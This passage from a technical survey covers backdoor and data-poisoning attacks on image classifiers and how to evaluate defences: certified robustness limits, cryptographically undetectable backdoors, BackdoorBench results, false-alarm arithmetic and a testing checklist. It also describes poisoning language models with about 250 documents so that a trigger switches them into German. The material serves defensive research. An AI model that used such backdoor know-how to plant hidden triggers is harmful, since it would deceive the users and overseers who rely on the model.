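Here ‖δ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. More noise hides a larger pattern, but more poisoned images make the pattern easier to learn and lower the limit.

The tests on CIFAR-10 used 1,000 models, σ = 0.2 and patterns of size 0.1, one of which was random noise blended over the whole image. RAB gave a correct, certified answer for 24.1% of the triggered images that had fooled an ordinary model. It classified 42.8% correctly when answers without a certificate were also counted. On larger photographs from ten ImageNet classes, with 200 models, it certified 9.2%.

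A pattern of size 0.1 is very faint. A 32×32 colour image has 3,072 pixel values, usually scaled from 0 to 1. A pattern of this size spread evenly over the image changes each value by 0.1/√3,072, or about 0.0018. That is less than half a level on the 0–255 scale, so rounding the values to save the image could erase the pattern.

The 2% blend in the earlier example changed a pixel value from 100 to 102. If every value changes by two levels, the pattern's size is 0.43. With σ = 0.2 and all 1,000 models in agreement, the largest pattern RAB could certify is about 0.49/√r, where r is the number of poisoned images. The limit is 0.065 for 57 poisoned images and 0.046 for 115. The 2% blend is more than nine times the limit for 115 images, and certifying it would take noise with σ near 1.9, which would leave little of the picture visible. Opaque triggers exceed the limits by even more. A 3×3 patch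 that changes each value by half the full range has a size of 2.6.

RAB also does not protect against an attacker who only relabels images, because its guarantee compares the model with one trained on the same labels, including any wrong ones, but without the trigger pattern.

*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) describes how to combine voting with noise on the incoming image. If a defender picks one of N separately trained models at random, the probability that R changes to the training data affected that model is at most R/N. The method adds this risk to the effect that a trigger of limited size could still have despite the noise. The resulting certificate guarantees that an image gets the same answer with the trigger as without it, which voting alone does not guarantee. But the certificate only covers tiny triggers.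 In one set of tests on handwritten digits, the maximum trigger size was 0.2, which is less than two brightness levels per pixel when spread evenly.

### A backdoor can look exactly like a natural feature

*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) proves that without knowledge of how clean data should look, nobody can distinguish a backdoor from a natural feature. Suppose every photograph with red glasses in a face dataset is labelled with the finance director's name. The director may like red glasses, or an attacker may have added photographs of a lookalike wearing them. If both explanations could produce the same files, a program that sees only the files must give the same answer in both cases.

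This result fully applies to an attacker who only supplies data. Detection is still possible, because a defender usually knows more than the files contain. A few trusted photographs of the director without glasses might settle the question. A defender can also make an assumption, as methods based on latent separability do. Khaddaj and colleagues assume that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the data, and derive from this a detector with theoretical guarantees. An attack like Adaptive-Blend, which weakens the link between the pattern and the label, might violate that assumption.

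Voting certificates avoid the problem because they don't try to decide which images are poisoned.

### Undetectable backdoors and control of training

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir use cryptography to build backdoors that no efficient test of the finished model can find. In one construction, the attacker modifies the model so that it checks each input for a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. Someone who can only query the model has practically no chance of finding an input that activates the backdoor.

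In another construction, even a defender who can read the weights can't tell the backdoored model from a clean one. The attacker follows the proper training procedure but tampers with its random numbers. This result applies to a simpler type of model that computes random features of the input, not to deep networks in general. Both constructions rely on standard cryptographic assumptions.

An attacker who only supplies data can't use either method, but the results matter to a buyer who has somebody else train the lock's model. Proof that the supplier ran the agreed training program would not rule out a backdoor, because the supplier could still have planted one by choosing the random numbers the program used.

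Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that altered-label poisoning can't give an attacker cryptographic secrecy. If a training procedure can learn the trigger rule from labelled examples, a defender with as many labelled examples can learn it by running the same procedure. If the rule is too hard to learn, poisoning can't plant it. In tests on four language models, the attacker planted a rule based on one secret position with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender recovered it with 85% to 93% accuracy. With a rule designed to be hard to learn, both accuracies were close to the 50% expected from guessing.

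The theorem is of limited use to a defender because it concerns reconstructing the trigger rule, not detecting or removing a backdoor. It also requires examples of triggered inputs, and a lock company that has never caught an intruder would have none. The theorem assumes that triggered inputs in training resemble those in use, but Chen and colleagues trained with a fainter pattern than they used in the attack. It does not cover poisoned images that the attacker has optimised around a secret key.

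### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) shows that a defender can sometimes neutralise even an undetectable backdoor using only the model's answers. The methods draw on random self-reducibility, a property of problems whose answer for one input can be computed from the answers for random inputs.

Adding up the price of a shopping basket is an example. To price a basket x, the defender chooses a random basket z, runs the model on x + z and on z, and subtracts the second price from the first. If the quantities wrap round like the hours on a clock, x + z is as random as z, so neither input reveals a trigger hidden in x. Suppose the model is wrong on 1% of random baskets. The chance that at least one of the two prices is wrong is at most 2%, so the result is right at least 98% of the time for every basket, including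 those with a trigger.

This works because prices add up, which is a fact about the task that an attacker cannot change. It therefore works against any attacker, whether they supplied data or controlled training. Face recognition has no obvious rule of this kind. If a random picture is added to a photograph of the receptionist, the correct label for the combined image would not help to identify the receptionist.

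## Judging whether a reported defence result will hold

Mathematical guarantees cover too few poisoned images to protect a system like the door lock, so a defender usually has to choose a defence from published experiments. These experiments' results depend heavily on how the researchers ran them. After Fine-Pruning, for example, the blended attack succeeded 8.3% of the time in one published test and 99.3% in another, though both used CIFAR-10 with 10% of the training data poisoned.

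### What defence papers usually test

Abad and colleagues reviewed 183 defence papers in November 2025. Over 73% of the defences were tested on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, or on CIFAR-10. Only about 20% of the papers used ImageNet-1K, the full 1,000-class version of ImageNet. Most papers tried between one and five attacks, and none of the five most popular attacks was newer than 2021.

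About 58% of the papers considered an adaptive attacker (67% at security conferences and 55% at AI conferences). A defender can learn little from the rest about how a defence would perform against an attacker who knew about it. The difference can be large, as when the Adaptive-Blend attack cut the share of poisoned images that SPECTRE found from 96% to 7%.

Only about 5% of the papers reported how long the defence took to run, and fewer than half reported clean accuracy. Clean accuracy may not apply to methods that only detect poisoned images or backdoored models. But a repair could remove a backdoor and also make the model much less accurate on clean data, which the attack success rate alone would not show.

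### A results table for the blended trigger

*Supplementary Material of "BackdoorBench"* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) reports results for nine defences against a Hello Kitty pattern blended into CIFAR-10 images at α = 0.2. Each cell below gives the attack's success rate, then clean accuracy, for a PreAct-ResNet18 network.

| Defence | 10% poisoned | 5% poisoned | 1% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
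| None | 99.9%, 93.5% | 99.6%, 93.7% | 94.9%, 93.8% |
| Fine-tuning | 96.1%, 92.8% | 98.8%, 93.3% | 92.0%, 93.5% |
| Fine-Pruning | 99.3%, 93.2% | 98.9%, 93.5% | 94.1%, 93.5% |
| NAD | 97.7%, 92.2% | 99.1%, 93.1% | 92.1%, 93.3% |
| Neural Cleanse | 99.9%, 93.5% | 99.6%, 93.7% | 65.9%, 91.0% |
| ANP | 2.2%, 86.6% | 12.0%, 88.0% | 37.0%, 86.9% |
| Activation Clustering | 99.7%, 88.5% | 98.9%, 91.5% | 86.1%, 89.8% |
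| Spectral Signatures | 99.8%, 90.4% | 99.4%, 91.4% | 93.3%, 93.3% |
| ABL | 0.7%, 77.3% | 0.0%, 65.8% | 0.2%, 66.3% |
| DBD | 100.0%, 69.9% | 100.0%, 75.0% | 8.0%, 70.2% |

ANP nearly eliminated the blended backdoor at 10% poisoning, but at 1% the attack still succeeded 37% of the time. A paper that tested only at 10% would miss this weakness. ABL removed the backdoor at all three poisoning rates, but lowered clean accuracy by 16 to 28 points. Neural Cleanse's results at 10% and 5% are almost identical to those with no defence, because it repairs a model only if it first detects a backdoor.

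This dependence on detection also makes averages misleading. When Wu and colleagues repeated their tests with five random seeds, Neural Cleanse detected the backdoor and sharply reduced the attack's success in some runs but did neither in others. An average success rate of 50% could mean that the defence worked completely in half the runs and not at all in the rest. ABL was also unstable, mainly when little of the training data was poisoned. When Abad and colleagues ran BadNets tests ten times, clean accuracy was stable for most defences, but attack success varied widely for more than half of them.

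Changing the network can reverse the ranking of two defences. At 10% poisoning on PreAct-ResNet18, ABL stopped the blended attack and Neural Cleanse did not. On VGG-19, the attack succeeded 99.5% of the time after ABL and 1.8% after Neural Cleanse. On a vision transformer, ABL again had no effect, while fine-tuning cut the attack's success to 7.2% but also reduced clean accuracy from 96.5% to 41.4%.

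Research teams can also get opposite results with the same defence. DBD failed completely here at 5% poisoning, but it cut the blended attack's success to 0.7% in Gao and colleagues' tests, which also used CIFAR-10 at 5%. Their trigger pattern was fainter (α = 0.1), and the networks or the length of training may also have differed. Before comparing new defences from two papers, a defender should look for an older defence that both papers tested. If its results differ widely between the papers, the figures for the new defences aren't comparable either.

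### More poison can make an attack easier to stop

For the 2024 version of BackdoorBench, Wu and colleagues ran 11,492 attack-defence pairings on four datasets and four networks, at poisoning rates from 0.1% to 10%. The blended trigger was hard to defend against on all four datasets. Overall, the defences did much worse on Tiny ImageNet than on the other three, which have smaller images or fewer classes.

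The larger study helps explain why results at one poisoning rate don't carry over to another. In one correct-label attack on CIFAR-10, ABL set aside 500 suspect images. All 500 were poisoned when the poisoning rate was 10%, but none were at 5%, so ABL had no poisoned images to unlearn.

Fine-tuning was also more effective against this attack with 10% poisoning than with 5%. Before fine-tuning, the backdoored model classified 99% of the clean fine-tuning images correctly at 5% poisoning but only 92% at 10%, which left more errors for fine-tuning to correct. Methods that filter out poisoned images tended to be less effective at the higher rate, probably because they missed more images when there were more to find.

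The attacker's choice of images to poison can also matter. Wu and colleagues compared random selection with three ways of choosing images that were difficult for a clean model. The choice made little difference at 10% poisoning but a noticeable one at 1%. A single run at a low rate may therefore reflect a lucky or unlucky selection.

### The same defences on larger datasets

Abad and colleagues also tested 15 defences themselves on MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K, using ResNet-18, VGG-19, DenseNet-121 and a vision transformer, ViT-B/16. The five attacks were BadNets, the ordinary blend, WaNet (a slight warping of the image), AdvDoor (an optimised pattern) and Narcissus (a correct-label attack). They poisoned 0.5%, 1%, 5% or 20% of the data and ran each defence on unpoisoned data as well. The 2,798 successful runs took more than 170 days of computing time.

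The table gives averages over the attacks and networks. BadExpert screens inputs while the model is in use. Without any attack or defence, the four networks averaged 79.9% accuracy on CIFAR-100 and 69.4% on ImageNet-1K.

| Defence | CIFAR-100, no poison: clean accuracy | CIFAR-100, 1% poison: attack success, clean accuracy | ImageNet-1K, 1% poison: attack success, clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
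| Meta-Sift | 12.6% | 22.7%, 12.3% | 0.2%, 70.8% |
| NAD | 68.3% | 33.2%, 64.5% | 50.0%, 0.1% |
| I-BAU | 39.6% | 24.6%, 40.2% | 0.9%, 2.1% |
| Spectral Signatures | 69.1% | 63.5%, 57.9% | 84.6%, 16.0% |
| SCALE-UP | 62.4% | 62.4%, 63.2% | 84.7%, 19.6% |
| BadExpert | 82.4% | 73.9%, 82.1% | 57.3%, 76.8% |

On ImageNet-1K, only Meta-Sift combined high accuracy with almost no attack success. This was also true for the blended trigger alone, which succeeded against it at most 0.7% of the time while clean accuracy stayed around 71%. But on CIFAR-100, Meta-Sift's accuracy was about 12% even with no poisoned data.

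The size of Meta-Sift's trusted selection may explain the difference. The selection is 5% of the dataset, or 25 images per class in CIFAR-100 and about 64 in ImageNet-1K. Even 64 images per class are too few to train a network from scratch to 71% accuracy, so the networks had probably already learned from clean images. If so, the result shows that Meta-Sift can preserve a good model, but not that a defender could train one on its selection.

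NAD was among the best defences on CIFAR-100 but made the ImageNet models unusable. Three defences, including incompatibility clustering, have no ImageNet-1K results because they did not finish within ten hours.

Abad and colleagues ran each defence with its default settings, and they acknowledge that this probably understated what several defences can do. A specialist might have got some of the failed ImageNet runs to work by tuning the settings. But the right settings can depend on the attack, which a defender doesn't know. The results are therefore a better guide to how a defence performs with its default settings than to how well it could perform.

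### When low attack success means a broken model

I-BAU's 0.9% attack success on ImageNet-1K is weak evidence that the defence works, because clean accuracy was 2.1% and a model that recognises almost nothing rarely chooses the target class.

A model can also fail by giving every image the same label. With ten equally common classes, its clean accuracy is then 10%, and its attack success rate is 100% if that label is the target class and 0% otherwise. Both results appear in the 2022 tables for DBD on VGG-19, where clean accuracy is 10.00% and attack success is 100% in some tests and 0% in others. The VGG-19 in those tests had no batch-normalisation layers, and Wu and colleagues report that DBD is stable when the network has them.

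Combined scores can hide the problem. BackdoorBench summarises each result with a defence effectiveness rate:

DER = (max(0, drop in attack success) − max(0, drop in clean accuracy) + 1) / 2

This measure can score a defence that ruins the model above one that does nothing, which scores 0.5. Suppose a defence turns a model with 93% accuracy and 100% attack success into one that always predicts the same class, which is not the attacker's target. Attack success falls by 1 and accuracy by 0.83, so the score is (1 − 0.83 + 1) / 2, or about 0.59.

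### When low attack success means a weak attack

The opposite mistake is to credit a defence with stopping an attack that would have failed anyway. In the 2022 BackdoorBench results on CIFAR-10, the two standard attacks needed very different amounts of poison. These are their success rates with no defence:

| Poisoning rate | Poisoned images | BadNets | Blended, α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 50 | 1.2% | 56.1% |
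| 0.5% | 250 | 50.1% | 93.3% |
| 1% | 500 | 74.7% | 94.9% |
| 5% | 2,500 | 88.7% | 99.6% |
| 10% | 5,000 | 95.0% | 99.9% |

When 0.1% of the training data is poisoned, BadNets succeeds only 1.2% of the time even without a defence, so a defence that did nothing could appear to work. The blended attack is a better test at that poisoning rate, but reducing its success to 50% would be hardly any improvement, because it succeeds only slightly more often than that without a defence.

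More poison doesn't always solve this problem, because the strength of an attack also depends on the dataset and the network. Abad and colleagues report these average success rates for the undefended blended attack:

| Dataset | DenseNet-121 | ResNet-18 | VGG-19 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| CIFAR-100 | 49.6% | 51.2% | 37.0% | 99.5% |
| ImageNet-1K | 89.8% | 84.7% | 87.2% | 90.8% |

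If a defence paper reported that this attack succeeded 40% of the time on CIFAR-100, that would be a modest improvement for ResNet-18 but a large one for ViT-B/16. The blended attack also lowered VGG-19's clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 72.4% to 54.4%, far more than a faint pattern normally does. The averages may include a few failed training runs.

Weak attacks also distort the results of tests for backdoors in finished models. AdvDoor and Narcissus succeeded less than 6% of the time on MNIST, so a detector that found nothing in those models had not necessarily missed anything.

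### Counting poisoned images as well as percentages

Abad and colleagues describe 0.5% poisoning as a subtle attack, but the same percentage means very different things in their three datasets. If the attacker changes the labels of images chosen evenly from all classes, the target class looks like this:

| Dataset | Training images | Poisoned images at 0.5% | Poisoned share of the target class |
|---|---|---|---|
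| MNIST | 60,000 | 300 | 5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 50,000 | 250 | 33% |
| ImageNet-1K | 1.28 million | 6,400 | 83% |

On ImageNet-1K, poisoned images would make up most of the target class, which was also a problem in the defence tests with worn objects. Such a test would provide little evidence of how well a defence works against an attacker who added only 100 images.

The October 2025 study of language models by Souly and colleagues is still the strongest evidence that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their percentage of the training data. In the 72 models they trained from scratch, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor at every model size, and the backdoor took hold at a similar point in training.

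In a second experiment, they continued training a 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoning rate between 0.1% and 5%. At every rate, the backdoor worked about equally well after the model had seen the same number of poisoned examples. The number of poisoned examples also mattered most in fine-tuning, where increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

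Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoors planted in the first stage of training would survive the later stages that turn a model into an assistant. When they continued training on clean text, the language-switching backdoor slowly weakened.

There is some evidence of a similar effect in images. At 0.1% poisoning, the blended attack succeeded 56.1% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 98.6% on ImageNet-1K, while BadNets succeeded 1.2% and 75.9% of the time. That 0.1% was 50 images in CIFAR-10 and about 1,280 in ImageNet-1K. The datasets also differ in image size and number of classes, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of poisoned images.

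### False alarms when poisoned images are rare

The percentage of poisoned images still matters a great deal to a defender who is searching for them. Suppose a face dataset, like the one from 2017, has 115 poisoned images among 600,000. A detector that finds 95% of the poisoned images and wrongly flags 1% of the clean ones will flag about 109 poisoned images and 6,000 clean ones, so fewer than 2% of its flags will be right.

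In general, if a share π of the images is poisoned and the detector has a detection rate R and a false-alarm rate F, the share of flags that are right is

πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

For the same detector, this gives:

| Poisoning rate | Flags that are right | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 91% | 93% |
| 1% | 49% | 65% |
| 0.1% | 9% | 16% |
| 0.019% (115 of 600,000) | 1.8% | 3.5% |

A paper that tested this detector at 10% poisoning could correctly report an F1 score of 93%. AUC wouldn't reveal the problem either, because it doesn't depend on how common the poison is. For half the flagged images in the face dataset to be poisoned, the detector could wrongly flag only about one clean image in 5,500.

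How much the false alarms matter depends on what the defender does with the flagged images. Deleting all 6,100 removes only 1% of the clean data and leaves about six poisoned images in the dataset, so the false alarms do little harm unless they include most of the pictures of a few unusual people. Checking the flagged images by hand, at ten seconds each, would take about 17 hours, which is a lot of work but far less than checking all 600,000.

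The number of flags is a poor way to tell whether an attack has happened. An unpoisoned dataset of the same size would produce about 6,000 flags, and chance would typically move that number up or down by 77, so the extra 109 could easily go unnoticed.

Counting flagged images by label would give a defender the clearest sign of the attack, which the total alone doesn't show. The detector would wrongly flag about five of an average person's 470 images, while the target would have about 114 flagged images. In practice, false alarms won't be spread so evenly, because some people's photographs vary more than others'.

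### A checklist for testing a defence

A defender who is reading a paper, or planning a test, can check the following:

1. The test gives the blend ratio α in training and in use separately, and includes patterns as faint as the ones the defender is worried about.
2. It gives the number of poisoned images and their share of the target class, as well as the poisoning rate.
3. It reports attack success and clean accuracy without the defence, for the same network and the same poisoned data.
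4. It includes an unpoisoned control, with the same defence run on clean data, to measure lost accuracy and false alarms.
5. It repeats each run with different random seeds and a different selection of poisoned images, and reports the spread as well as the average.
6. It includes an informed attacker who targets the defence's main assumption, with an attack that works well when the defence is absent.
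7. If the system uses a camera, the test includes photographs of real objects, worn by different people and taken from different angles and in different light.
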